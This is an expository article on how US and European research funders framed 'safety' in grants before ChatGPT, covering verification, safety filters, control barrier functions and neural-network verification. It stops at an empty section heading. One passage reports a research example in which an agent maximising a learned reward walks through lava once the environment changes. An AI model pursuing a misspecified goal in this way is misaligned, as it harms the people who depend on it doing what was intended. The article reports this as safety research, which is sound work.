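# How public research funders framed AI safety before large language models

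## What is a grant record, and what did "safety" mean to research funders?

Public research funders are state bodies that pay universities and other organisations to do research. For decades before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, they funded work on making automated systems safe, much of it in three fields. Verification means showing, by proof or exhaustive search, that a model of a system meets its specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Control engineering is the design of rules for steering a physical system, such as a car or an aircraft, based on measurements of its state. Automated planning is the branch of AI that computes a sequence of actions to reach a stated goal.

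Today "AI safety" often refers to alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what people intend, including when the intention is hard to specify. It is not obvious whether the older work dealt with that problem or only with related ones. That depends on how a text frames safety, meaning what it presents as the danger, what needs protection, and what would count as a solution. Grant paperwork is good evidence of framing because funders and applicants had to explain there why the work deserved money.

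### The funders

Congress created the US National Science Foundation (NSF) in 1950 to support research in all fields of science and engineering. NSF's *Proposal & Award Policies & Procedures Guide (PAPPG)* contrasts NSF with federal agencies whose research serves a specific mission, such as health or defence. The two mission agencies that matter most for automated systems are the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which runs fixed-term programmes for the military, and NASA, which works on aviation as well as spaceflight. In Europe, the European Research Council (ERC) funds "frontier research" on topics that applicants choose. The UK has separate research councils for groups of disciplines, and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council covers computing.

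Some of this money goes out through open competitions, in which researchers propose whatever they like and compete on quality. The rest goes through themed programmes, in which the funder publishes a call (or solicitation) setting out the problems it wants solved. NSF and the UK councils do both, DARPA works almost wholly by theme, and the ERC's main grants are open. Applicants in an open competition decide for themselves whether to raise dangers, while those answering a themed call are responding to the funder's own statement. Labels that a funder attaches later are weaker evidence than proposals or calls. For example, the ERC publishes reports on what its portfolio contributes to "human-centric and trustworthy AI", a policy term that covers safety, robustness, interpretability, fairness and privacy. These reports sort projects after the ERC has chosen them, so they reveal little about why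 the projects were funded.

### One project and its records

The project *Verified Human Interfaces, Control, and Learning for Semi-Autonomous Systems*, or VeHICaL, ran from September 2016 to August 2021 under Sanjit Seshia at the University of California, Berkeley. It concerned cyber-physical systems, in which software and physical machinery act on each other, particularly cars and drones that share control with a person. TerraSwarm (2016), a research centre that included two of the investigators, reported that NSF had awarded VeHICaL $4.6 million over five years.

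VeHICaL was probably funded under NSF's 2015 themed call, *Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)*. Its dates and award number, 1545126, suggest this, since the first two digits of an NSF number give the fiscal year of the proposal. NSF drafted the call jointly with other agencies, including NASA and the Federal Highway Administration, and offered about $34 million. VeHICaL belongs to the largest class of awards, "Frontier" projects of $1 million to $7 million, of which NSF expected to fund about two.

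The word "safety" appears throughout the call. Applicants should ask how to design systems that stay safe, secure and resilient in unanticipated environments, and how to preserve safety while testing far fewer cases. Some systems must show "provably safe behaviors". The danger described is that systems become too complex for engineers to predict, as when minor events in a power grid escalate into widespread failures. The proposed remedy is better models, verification and certification. This wording is good evidence of what NSF and its partners thought the problem was in 2015. For proposals due from early 2017, NSF revised the programme's wording to stress rapid verification for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. VeHICaL had been funded to work on that subject some months earlier, so researchers may influence funders as well as being influenced by them.

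Peer review comes next, and the public sees almost none of it. Panels of outside experts judged each 2015 proposal on two criteria, intellectual merit (the potential to advance knowledge) and broader impacts (the potential to benefit society). Frontier proposals also needed strong plans for collaboration, education and outreach. None of these criteria mentions safety, although a reviewer could have given credit for it under either of the first two. Reviewers advise and NSF staff decide. NSF keeps the reviews confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether a promise of safety helped VeHICaL win. They also cannot see what unsuccessful proposals promised, because NSF's award database lists only the winners. According to its 2023 guide, NSF funds about 11,300 of more than 43,600 proposals a year.

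An award abstract is the short public summary of a funded project. At NSF, it can combine the applicant's case for the project with the agency's justification for funding it. Social Science Space's *NSF Clarifies Policy on Award Abstracts and Titles* (2014) reported that the agency sent universities a notice on 29 May 2014 defining the abstract as "an NSF document" that describes the project and justifies the spending of federal funds. The non-technical part serves as the public justification, while the technical part may be a modified version of the summary that the applicant sent in. A later edition of the agency's guide, quoted in Social Science Space's *NSF Changes Guidelines for Informative Titles, Abstracts*, adds that the programme officer may ask the investigator to help write the abstract.

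CPS-VO's *VeHICaL* (2018) reproduces the project's abstract from the programme's online archive. The abstract never uses the word "safe" or "safety". The researchers promise "provable guarantees" and "correctness properties" instead. Otherwise, the abstract follows the call closely. NSF told Frontier applicants to test their theory on a prototype or testbed and to plan for outreach, and the abstract names two kinds of vehicle for testing and four outreach activities. Applicants had reason to follow the call, because in an early edition NSF asked all of them to name the programme's themes in the project summary, which staff often adapt into the abstract. NSF's 2009 questions and answers for the programme include one from an imagined researcher whose area "is not mentioned in the solicitation" and who wonders whether to apply.

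So an abstract is decent evidence of what applicants, and the staff who edited them, thought would justify the money. It is weaker evidence of what the researchers then did, since the plan comes before the work and NSF leaves the conduct of the research to the recipient. A search of abstracts for "safety" would miss VeHICaL, yet the papers in the project's archive include one on "Guaranteed Safe Motion Planning" and another on filtering out unsafe control signals. *VeHICaL* (Seshia, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019), a set of slides for a meeting that year, gives "safety-critical" as a reason why the work mattered. Any study that sorts grants by abstract has the same problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues*, which classified a sample of NSF awards by title and abstract, warns that the method may miss aims that appear only in the full proposal. Counting grants is also difficult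 because one project can have several award numbers, as VeHICaL does with three.

Papers come last, often years after the call. The archive lists *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) with VeHICaL's award number. A reward function is a formula that scores an agent's behaviour, and the agent tries to maximise the score. People find it hard to write such formulas for driving, so Sadigh and colleagues had a person compare two possible trajectories at a time, and their algorithm chose the comparisons that would rule out the most candidate formulas. The project's abstract lists "learning" among its techniques, but a reader could not guess from it that the grant would be linked to research on how a machine can find out what people want.

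The link between a paper and its funders is usually the funding acknowledgement, which the researchers write themselves. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) acknowledges VeHICaL, two other NSF awards, two DARPA programmes, the Army Research Laboratory and Toyota, all for funding the work "in part". The acknowledgement doesn't separate what NSF paid for from what Toyota paid for, and it would be a mistake to infer any sponsor's intentions from the paper's argument.

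### Four meanings of "safety"

In its plainest sense, safety means that a system causes no physical accidents. The highway and aviation sections of the 2015 call use the word this way. NASA wanted research on bringing drones into shared airspace, including "sense-and-avoid" technology and ways to keep aircraft apart. The danger is a collision that harms people or aircraft, and success would show up in accident statistics.

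Computer scientists also use "safety" in a logical sense. A safety property specifies that some bad event never happens, and whoever writes the specification decides which event counts as bad. It could be a car hitting a pedestrian or two documents reaching a printer at once, so an applicant could promise to verify safety without mentioning accidents. CPS-VO's *Rigorous Integration of Decision Procedures and Numerical Algorithms*, the abstract of an NSF award to the verification researcher Edmund Clarke, promises "safety verification" for hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches, as a car does when it changes gear. The difficulty it describes is mathematical, because the proofs require reasoning about nonlinear formulas over the real numbers, which was long thought intractable.

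Safety also meant dependable software, which keeps working when parts of it fail and which a regulator can certify. The danger in this sense is a fault that a good architecture contains. The programme's first call, the 2008 edition of NSF's *Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)*, warned that certification had come to take more than half the total cost of some systems, and it envisioned "failure-free" ones. One award in the CPS-VO archive, to Tarek Abdelzaher at the University of Illinois, has a title about building "Safety-critical Systems from Unsafe Components".

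The fourth meaning concerns an AI system that works as built but pursues the wrong goal. In an example from Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, an agent on a grid should reach a charging tile without touching lava. A standard algorithm infers a reward function from demonstrations of the task, and an agent that maximises this reward avoids the lava and recharges. The researchers then remove one charging tile and change nothing else. Under the same reward, the best-scoring path now leads through the lava, even though no component has failed. They connect the case to people's poor record at foreseeing what a reward will lead to, which they call "a serious problem for AI safety".

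One piece of research can involve several of these meanings. To remedy a wrong goal, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues propose learning a yes-or-no specification instead of a numerical score. The first clause of their specification, "never touch lava", is a safety property in the logical sense. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, likewise infer from an agent's behaviour what it was forbidden to do. They want hard prohibitions because cars should not hit pedestrians. S. Shankar Sastry was one of VeHICaL's investigators.

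An abstract may also use "safety" in a different sense from the one a later reader would choose. Another NSF award, number 1849952, was for learning people's preferences from comparisons and rankings, a method that alignment researchers would recognise. The abstract's stated justification is the efficiency and safety of robots and driverless cars, which is safety in the accident sense. NSF's repository of papers links *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* to the same award. A reader looking for alignment research would count the award, while a reader going by the funder's stated reasons would classify it as road safety and robotics. Both classifications are defensible, so anyone describing what public money supported has to specify whether they are going by the reasons given or the research done.

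### The period

The relevant records run from about 1990 to November 2022. The end date is firmer than the start date because ChatGPT changed what applicants and funders could assume a reader knew about AI. The years from 2020 to 2022 are a transition, because large language models existed (OpenAI announced GPT-3 in 2020) but few funding calls mentioned them. Established sponsors continued to fund research on wrong goals in those years. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), on helping engineers write reward functions, acknowledges NSF, the Air Force Office of Scientific Research and the Office of Naval Research. By contrast, a later NSF abstract, *Characterizing the Meaning of Human Preferences for AI Alignment*, has alignment in its title and states in its second sentence that large language models often fail to follow instructions.

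Publication dates make this boundary unclear, so the date of the call or award is a better guide to how funders framed safety. VeHICaL's call probably dates from 2015, its award from 2016 and its papers from 2017 onwards, so a paper published in 2021 could have been funded under a call written six years earlier.

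## How did verification research put safety into public grants?

Verification gave funders a kind of safety that researchers could define exactly and prove. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport introduced the idea in 1977 in work on programs that run several processes at once. An NSF grant partly funded its development in Alpern and Schneider's *Defining Liveness* (1985), which sets out the definitions below.

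### Safety and liveness

Alpern and Schneider treat each run of a program as an infinite sequence of states. If the program stops, its last state repeats forever. A property is a set of such sequences, and a program has the property if all its possible runs belong to the set.

A property P is a safety property if every run that violates it goes wrong at some definite point, after which nothing can put it right. Write σ for a run, σᵢ for its first i states, and β for an infinite continuation. Then P is a safety property when

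$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\ \forall \beta:\ \sigma_i\beta \notin P$$

Tripakis (2019), in *Safety and Liveness*, calls σᵢ, an opening part of a run that is enough to show the run breaks a safety rule, a "bad prefix". For example, if the rule is that two trains must never be on a single-track bridge at the same time, any run that breaks it has a first moment when both are on the bridge. A recording that stops at that moment is enough to prove the violation.

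A liveness property requires something good to happen eventually, for example that every waiting train crosses the bridge. No finite recording can refute this, because the train might still cross later. Formally, every finite sequence of states α has some continuation that satisfies the property:

$$\forall \alpha\ \exists \beta:\ \alpha\beta \in P$$

Adding a deadline turns the requirement into a safety property. If every train must cross within an hour of arriving, a recording of a train waiting longer than an hour is a bad prefix.

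Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. A program is totally correct, for example, if it never stops with a wrong answer (safety) and eventually stops (liveness). The distinction is useful because safety and liveness need different proofs. The Office of Naval Research and NSF funded Alpern and Schneider's *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (1986), which links safety to arguments about what stays true throughout a run. Liveness needs an argument that the system keeps making progress and eventually does what is required.

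A safety proof can therefore leave out a lot of what people want. A bridge that no train ever enters satisfies the rule perfectly.

### Proof by inductive invariant

Suppose a controller protects the bridge with a token, which the signal box holds at the start. The box can hand its token to train A or train B, and a train can hand its token back. Only a train with a token may cross, so the bad event is both trains holding one. This is a railway version of the lock server in the lecture slides *EECS498-003 Formal Verification of Systems Software* (2024).

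The box, train A and train B each either hold a token or don't, which gives eight conceivable states:

| Who holds a token | Can the controller reach it? | At most one token? | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Yes (start) | Yes | Yes |
| Train A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Train B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody | No | Yes | Yes |
| Box and train A | No | No | Yes |
| Box and train B | No | No | Yes |
| Both trains | No | No | No |
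| Box and both trains | No | No | No |

The controller's safety can't be proved by showing that every step from a safe state leads to another safe state, because some steps don't. For example, the state in which the box and train A both hold tokens is safe, but the box can then pass its token to train B, causing the bad event. The controller never reaches that first state, but this still has to be proved.

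The remedy is to prove the stronger claim that there is never more than one token. This claim holds at the start, and every step preserves it because a handover moves the token without creating another. It also rules out both bad states. An inductive invariant is a set of states that contains the initial states and is closed under the system's steps. By induction on the number of steps, it contains every state the system can reach, so if it excludes the bad states, the system is safe.

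Such a proof only has to examine single steps, even when there are infinitely many possible runs. In the University of Washington's *Lecture 4*, a robot starts at the point (0, 5) on an infinite grid. Each move takes it one square north or one square southeast, and it must stay out of a circle of radius 3 around the origin. A move southeast leaves x + y unchanged and a move north increases it, so x + y never falls below 5. Every point with x + y ≥ 5 is more than 3.5 from the origin, so the robot can't enter the circle.

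Finding a suitable invariant is usually the hard part, and researchers are still working on it. In *Simplifying Safety Proofs with Forward-Backward Reasoning and Prophecy*, Frenkel, McMillan and colleagues (2026) note that invariants for complex systems can be hard to check, let alone discover. They break safety proofs into simpler steps and apply the method to Paxos and Raft, two protocols that let a group of computers agree despite failures. *CIll* (2026) presents a way to generate invariants with language models.

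### High Confidence Software and Systems

US agencies grouped verification with other research on dependable computing under the name High Confidence Software and Systems (HCSS). HCSS was a budget category rather than a grant programme, and it belonged to NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research across agencies. NITRD's *Supplement to the President's Budget* (2006) lists HCSS as one of eight areas in which 12 agencies coordinated their plans. NITRD's budget documents are good evidence of how the agencies jointly justified this research, but weaker evidence of what any one agency asked applicants to do.

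According to the *Supplement to the President's FY 2005 Budget*, the agencies added "Software" to the category's name in fiscal year 2001. The main participants by then were NSF, the National Security Agency (NSA), NASA, DARPA, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the National Institutes of Health. The Air Force Research Laboratory, the Office of Naval Research and the regulators of aviation and medical devices also took part. The combined budget was between $144 million and $153 million in each of fiscal years 2004 and 2005.

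In the 2005 supplement, the agencies wanted "affordable and predictable high levels of safety, security, reliability, and survivability". NITRD (2005) repeated this wording for fiscal year 2006. For fiscal year 2009, NITRD wrote that systems must be "reliable, predictable, adaptable, robust, safe, scalable, secure, stable" and often certifiably dependable. In all three years, the agencies wanted safety together with several other qualities.

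The agencies were more specific about the obstacle, which was certification. Regulators already required evidence that aircraft and medical devices were safe, and according to the 2005 supplement, producing it took "overwhelming cost, time, and effort" and delayed new technology. This concern dated back at least to February 2000, when the aviation regulator hosted a workshop with NASA, DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory. Slides published by NITRD (2001) list the cost of certification among the major research needs the workshop identified. So the agencies mostly presented verification as a cheaper and more reliable way to meet existing safety requirements. They were concerned with physical harm, although the proofs they hoped to use dealt with safety in the logical sense.

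In the 2005 supplement, NSF listed 20 current projects as representative of its work on trustworthy systems. Judging by their titles, most were about security, including encryption, intrusion detection and denial-of-service attacks. Three were listed under "High Confidence Control", including one on generating embedded controllers by algorithm. None of the 20 titles contains the word "safe" or "safety".

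Autonomous systems appear in these documents well before deep learning became common. The 2005 supplement lists high confidence in software for "model-based autonomy and adaptive control" among NASA's needs. NASA's plans also mention machine learning as a tool for exploring what a program might do. The agencies planned a workshop for the following year on certifying autonomous vehicles, and the Air Force was working out how to certify drones. By fiscal year 2009, cyber-physical systems were at the top of the HCSS priorities, and NSF was setting up its own programme for them.

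The researchers did not necessarily share the agencies' motives. Tony Hoare, a pioneer of program verification, recalled in the NSA magazine The Next Wave that in the 1960s he had thought the topic "highly suited to pure academic research". He wrote that ideals of "total program correctness" had driven the field.

### Why learned components broke the method

By the mid-2010s, verification worked on some substantial pieces of conventional software. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) cites seL4, the core of an operating system, which researchers had checked mathematically against a formal specification. It also cites HACMS, a DARPA programme for building high-assurance software with formal methods. Both efforts relied on code that people could examine and a written statement of what it should do.

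In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry explained why verification was difficult to extend to systems that learn. They proposed a research agenda, "Verified AI", for building AI systems with strong, ideally provable, assurances that they meet mathematically specified requirements. They wrote the paper for a workshop on safety and control for AI at Carnegie Mellon University and revised it in October 2017. The risks they mention are errors in AI software, cyber-attacks and unsafe AI systems, and most of their examples involve cars that drive themselves at least part of the time.

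A verifier needs a property to check, a model of the system and a model of its environment. Machine learning complicates all three. For example, an engineer can specify that a car must not hit a pedestrian, but Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can write a formal specification for recognizing pedestrians in camera images. People train a network on examples largely because they don't know how to state the rule.

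The system is also hard to model. In earlier work, the verifier started from a C program or a circuit design, which engineers knew precisely. A trained network has thousands of parameters or more, and reading them doesn't reveal what rule the network follows. The network may also keep learning after deployment, so a proof about an earlier version may not hold for the current one.

The environment is a further problem because there are too many possible inputs. Engineers who verified device drivers could assume that the environment might do almost anything and still get a useful answer. Seshia and colleagues argue that for a car in rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to list the relevant variables, and that allowing for every conceivable behaviour would produce too many false alarms to be useful. Ordinary testing is not enough either, because changes to an image that are too small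 for people to notice can make a network misclassify it.

The agenda was largely publicly funded. The revised version acknowledges four NSF awards, a defence fellowship for graduate students, and the TerraSwarm centre, which DARPA and the semiconductor industry sponsored. One of the NSF awards, VeHICaL, started two months after the first version came out, so it can only have supported the revision.

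### Proving properties of a neural network

One response was to verify the trained network directly. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) did this for an experimental version of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. ACAS Xu chose an aircraft's action from a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which was a lot for certified aviation hardware. Its developers had tried replacing the table with 45 neural networks totalling less than three megabytes. Each network receives five numbers, including the distance and speed of the other aircraft (the intruder), and scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", and weak and strong turns to the left and right.

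Engineers had tested an earlier version of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But the inputs vary continuously, so some cases always remain untested. Katz and colleagues wanted proofs that covered every input in a given range.

The difficulty comes from each network's 300 ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. If the case for every unit is known, the network reduces to linear equations, which a standard algorithm called the simplex method handles well. But with 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, a 91-digit number. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every instance.

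Reluplex extends the simplex method to delay choosing between cases. The user states a property, and the program searches for an input that violates it. If the search rules out every possibility, the property holds. During the search, the program lets some units hold inconsistent values and repairs them one at a time. It splits a unit into its two cases only when repeated repairs fail. It also narrows the range of values each unit could take, which often shows that only one case is possible. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting about 10% of the units, they could settle the rest without further splitting.

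They tested ten properties, some on a single network and others on dozens. Six held on every network tested, including one, tested on 42 networks, which required that a network never output "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead under certain conditions. A seventh held on 41 of 45 networks, and the other four tests timed out. The 41 proofs took more than four days of computing. The test of an eighth property timed out completely. The ninth failed because Reluplex found an input for which the network's advice was inconsistent with the original table. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The tenth property failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested.

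This was a big advance on earlier tools, which had handled networks of 10 to 20 hidden units. But Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, so Katz and colleagues could not fully guarantee its answers. Their proofs also covered only the advisories. They left it to future work to show that an aircraft following them would avoid a collision.

It is not clear that public research funders paid for any of this. According to the acknowledgement, a grant from the chipmaker Intel partly supported the work. The acknowledgement names no public grant, but it thanks an official at the Federal Aviation Administration for comments.

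Later researchers have applied the approach to other kinds of network. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) is a framework for verifying convolutional networks, which are widely used on images. As of 2026, people can verify some properties of some trained networks if they can state each property as a precise condition on inputs and outputs.

### DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme

DARPA created a funding programme, Assured Autonomy, to address the problem of learned components. In its announcement, DARPA (2017) described the danger mainly as an obstacle to deployment. Sandeep Neema, who managed the programme, said that using autonomous vehicles in safety-critical military roles remained "challenging and controversial". Existing safety standards assumed that a person was in control and that a system stopped learning once it was in use.

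A slide that DARPA prepared for potential applicants compares two car braking systems. Engineers could assure the safety of a brake pedal that works by electronic signal, but not of a system that uses a neural network to interpret camera images and brakes automatically to avoid collisions.

The announcement also discusses driving the vehicles and comparing their accident rate with that of human drivers. DARPA objected that this would take millions of physical trials, perhaps over decades. Simulation could reduce the number but gave little confidence about rare disasters. DARPA therefore asked researchers for tools that provide evidence that a system meets "explicitly stated functional and safety goals". Its *Assured Autonomy* page calls the aim "continual assurance", meaning that the evidence would have to be updated as the system learned.

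Three years later, the agency described the danger in much the same way. DARPA (2020) called machine learning "inherently unpredictable" and wrote that limited trust in such systems was impeding their use in critical defence situations. This resembles the HCSS complaint about certification, except that in the earlier documents the problem was that safety evidence cost too much, whereas DARPA thought nobody yet knew how to produce it for learning systems.

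### Who writes the specification?

All this work assumed that someone could write down the specification. An inductive invariant shows that a system avoids the bad states, but a person has to specify which states are bad. Alpern and Schneider had noticed this in 1985. They thought it naive to hope for a proof that their definitions were correct, because "good things" and "bad things" are not well-defined concepts.

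Researchers and agencies knew that specifications were hard to write but usually treated this as an engineering problem. In the 2005 HCSS supplement, NASA observed that as systems become more complex, "the line between specifying behavior and designing behavior is blurring". Its answer was a method to help systems and software engineers use the same vocabulary.

Seshia and colleagues dealt with the difficulty more directly. They suggested specifying the whole vehicle instead of the learned component, for example by requiring it to keep a minimum distance from every object while it is moving. That is much easier to state than a definition of a pedestrian. However, the car has to measure the distance with its own sensors, so if its perception system misses a pedestrian, a monitor that depends on the same system may miss the violation too. The researchers also proposed inferring likely specifications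 from examples of behaviour, an idea Seshia's group pursued in the work on grids with lava and charging tiles.

Even for a narrow task, experts can write the wrong specification. The property that failed on 35 of the 36 ACAS Xu networks required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is far away and much slower. The networks had a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, so one that had just advised a turn might continue to do so even with the intruder far away. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was later judged acceptable, so the fault lay in the property and the networks did not need to change.

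## How did control engineering carry safety into work on learning systems?

Control engineers decide what a machine should do next while it is running, so their idea of safety depends on what it can still do afterward. An action may break no rule but still leave the machine unable to avoid disaster. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes this as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control.

Engineers therefore look for a safe set, which is a set of states that contains no forbidden state and in which every state has at least one available action that keeps the system in the set. It resembles an inductive invariant, which every step of the system must preserve, but is less demanding because it needs only one such action in each state. Other actions may take the system out of the set, provided that something stops the controller from choosing them.

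### A braking example

Suppose a car is travelling at speed v towards a stationary obstacle at distance s, and its brakes can slow it by at most a. Under full braking it stops after v/a seconds. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it needs a distance of

$$\frac{v}{a}\cdot\frac{v}{2}=\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A car that decelerates at 5 m/s² under full braking needs 4 seconds and 40 metres to stop from 20 m/s. From 30 m/s it needs 90 metres. The safe set contains every combination of speed v and distance to the obstacle s for which s is at least v²/(2a), where a is the deceleration under full braking. A car doing 20 m/s at 30 metres from the obstacle is already outside the safe set, because even if it brakes fully, it will hit the obstacle at 10 m/s.

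A safety filter is a program that sits between a learned controller and the car, checks each proposed action and replaces the dangerous ones. While the car is travelling at 20 m/s and is more than 40 metres from the obstacle, the filter passes the controller's commands through unchanged. The controller may accelerate, although this increases the distance the car needs to stop. When the remaining distance falls to the stopping distance, v²/(2a), the filter overrides the controller and brakes fully. From then on, the two distances shrink at the same rate, so the car stops just as it reaches the obstacle.

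The filter requires no information about how the controller works or what it has learned, which is why the method appeals to people working with neural networks.

In practice the filter needs some margin. If it checks the distance ten times a second, a car at 20 m/s travels 2 metres between checks. The requirements listed in the survey *Physical AI* (2026) include enough lead time for sensing and switching delays, and rules for returning control to the learned controller without switching back and forth too often.

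### Reachability analysis

For a car and a wall, the safe set follows from school physics. A drone in gusty wind needs a more general method. One option is Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, which treats the problem as a game between the controller and an opponent who picks the worst possible disturbances. In slightly simplified notation, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, define the value of a state as

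$$V(x)=\max_{u}\,\min_{w}\,\inf_{t\ge 0}\ \ell\big(\phi(x,t;u,w)\big)$$

Here x is the current state, such as the car's distance and speed. u is all the control actions from now on, and w is all the disturbances, which must stay within a range engineers specify. φ(x,t;u,w) is the state after time t. The function ℓ is zero or positive in allowed states and negative in forbidden ones, and engineers can use the distance to the nearest forbidden state. The infimum (inf) gives the value of ℓ at the worst moment of the journey.

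V(x) measures how close the system comes to failure when the controller responds as well as possible to the worst disturbances. The safe set consists of all states where V(x) ≥ 0. In the braking example, with no disturbances and ℓ equal to the distance from the obstacle, V is s − v²/(2a), the gap that would remain after an emergency stop.

The calculation also gives the best emergency action for each state, but the computation required grows quickly with the number of variables. If a computer tabulates V at 100 values of each variable, two variables require 10,000 entries and six require a trillion.

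### Control barrier functions

A cheaper option is for an engineer to propose a function h that is zero or positive exactly on the safe set, then check a condition on how fast h changes. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, consider systems of the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u. Here ẋ is the rate at which the state changes, f(x) is the part that happens whatever the controller does, and g(x)u is the effect of the current action u. The function h is a control barrier function if, at every state in a region containing the safe set,

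$$\sup_{u\in U}\big[L_f h(x)+L_g h(x)\,u+\alpha(h(x))\big]\ge 0$$

U is the set of available actions, and the supremum (sup) means that the condition is tested on the best of them. L_f h(x) is the rate at which h changes because of f, and L_g h(x)u is the rate at which it changes because of the action. Their sum is ḣ, the total rate of change of h, so the condition requires an action for which ḣ ≥ −α(h). The engineer chooses α, a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The system may use up its margin quickly when the margin is large, but the permitted rate falls to zero at the boundary.

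Earlier versions of the condition required h never to decrease. Ames and colleagues considered this too restrictive because it would stop even a distant car from using any of its safety margin.

For the car, h is s − v²/(2a) and the action u is the acceleration, so ḣ = −v − vu/a. If the engineer sets α(h) to half of h per second, the condition becomes u ≤ a(h/(2v) − 1). At 20 m/s the limits are:

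| Distance to obstacle | Margin h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 80 m | 40 m | 0 |
| 60 m | 20 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s² |

This filter brakes gradually, whereas the simpler one does nothing until 40 metres and then brakes as hard as it can. At each moment, the gradual filter picks the permitted action closest to the one the controller proposed. Because the limit is linear in u, finding that action is a quadratic program, a kind of optimization problem that computers solve quickly. Ames and colleagues report that related programs had already run 200 to 1,000 times a second on a walking robot and on scale-model cars.

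The researchers tried the method in simulation on adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed but slows down behind other traffic. Keeping a safe distance was a hard constraint and reaching the chosen speed was a soft one, so the program let the car fall below the chosen speed whenever the two conflicted. The first version kept its distance but accelerated and braked beyond typical comfort limits, because the researchers had set no limit on the force at the wheels. They then derived a barrier function that took limited braking into account. Their barrier function for lane keeping contains the same v²/(2a) term as the braking example, but v is sideways speed and a is sideways acceleration.

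The researchers based the constraints on driving practice and road dimensions rather than deriving them mathematically. For cruise control, they used a driving rule of thumb that amounts to staying 1.8 seconds behind the car in front. For lane keeping, they subtracted the width of a typical car from that of a US lane, which left about 0.9 metres on each side.

### A drone that learned near the ground

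Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, using rewards. This is a problem for a physical machine, because some errors may destroy it. Earlier demonstrations had relied on a human pilot ready to take over, an empty test track or a safety net. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017), Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues wanted a filter that would work with any learning algorithm and interfere as little as possible.

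They tested it on a small quadrotor drone that was learning to follow a vertical path close to the ground. Their model treated the drone as a simple point mass, with a bound on the forces that the model left out. From this they computed a safe set. The learning algorithm could choose any action inside the set, and the filter imposed a computed safe action at the boundary. The drone learned a suitable controller without crashing.

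Fisac and colleagues then switched on a fan, a disturbance the drone had never encountered. A filter that relied only on the original bound could let the drone hit the ground, so theirs also took over early if the drone's measured motion disagreed with its predicted motion. It compared the two using a statistical model called a Gaussian process. With this check, the drone backed away from the disturbed air.

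Public money supported both this work and the work on barrier functions. Ames and colleagues acknowledge three awards from NSF's Cyber-Physical Systems programme. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge two projects from the same programme, as well as research funding from the US Navy and Air Force and support from the EU.

### NSF's Cyber-Physical Systems programme

NSF opened the programme with a call in 2008 and expected to spend about $30 million on 30 to 40 awards in the first competition. NSF complained that computer scientists worked with discrete mathematics and engineers with continuous mathematics, so each group designed its half of a system separately. Without a theory covering both, it was "impossible to guarantee safety and performance by design". Engineers had to rely on testing, which was becoming unmanageable as systems grew more complex.

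The promised benefits included cars or aircraft that avoid collisions on their own, more precise robotic surgery, and automated traffic control. NSF listed safety, autonomy, efficiency and usability among seven qualities in which future systems would far exceed existing ones. It wanted algorithms that let systems "operate reliably and safely in unpredictable and unstructured environments". Fisac and colleagues later worked on a similar problem, although NSF didn't mention machine learning in its description of the research it wanted.

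Demand was much higher than NSF had planned for. According to NSF's *CPS* (2010), slides on the first year, researchers submitted 642 proposals asking for $580 million. NSF awarded $45 million, including $15.8 million of economic stimulus money. It funded 30 small projects, 26 medium ones and two large ones, or about 11% of the projects proposed. One of the large projects was ActionWebs, led by Claire Tomlin at Berkeley, which later helped pay for the drone experiment. NSF also warned in the slides against proposals "recycled from a focused disciplinary research program", so programme staff evidently expected some applicants to relabel existing work.

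By the call for fiscal year 2013, NSF had made confidence part of the programme's stated goal, which was to develop the science needed to build complex systems "upon which people can depend with high confidence". The phrase "high confidence" had already appeared in the federal budget category that had covered verification, and NSF attached no probability or other threshold to it. NSF had also added security and resilience to safety in its list of desired qualities. It now planned to spend about $32 million a year on 20 to 32 awards.

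In the 2013 call, NSF also linked autonomy more directly to safety, arguing that more autonomous systems required greater assurance. It asked for engineering principles for systems that involve "adaptation and autonomy", and wanted engineers to be able to keep a system certified as it changed. NSF's account of its research priorities still didn't mention machine learning. The revision for early 2017 also emphasized verifying autonomous and semi-autonomous systems.

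Some researchers had brought learning into the programme from the start. One of the first awards went to Pieter Abbeel and two colleagues at Berkeley for "Learning for Control of Synthetic and Cyborg Insects in Uncertain Dynamic Environments". An undated list in the CPS-VO archive covers more than 110 early projects. Six titles contain "safety" and three contain "learning", but none contains both. Titles leave out a lot, but these suggest that few early applicants presented safe learning as a subject in its own right.

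### What "safe" meant in six awards

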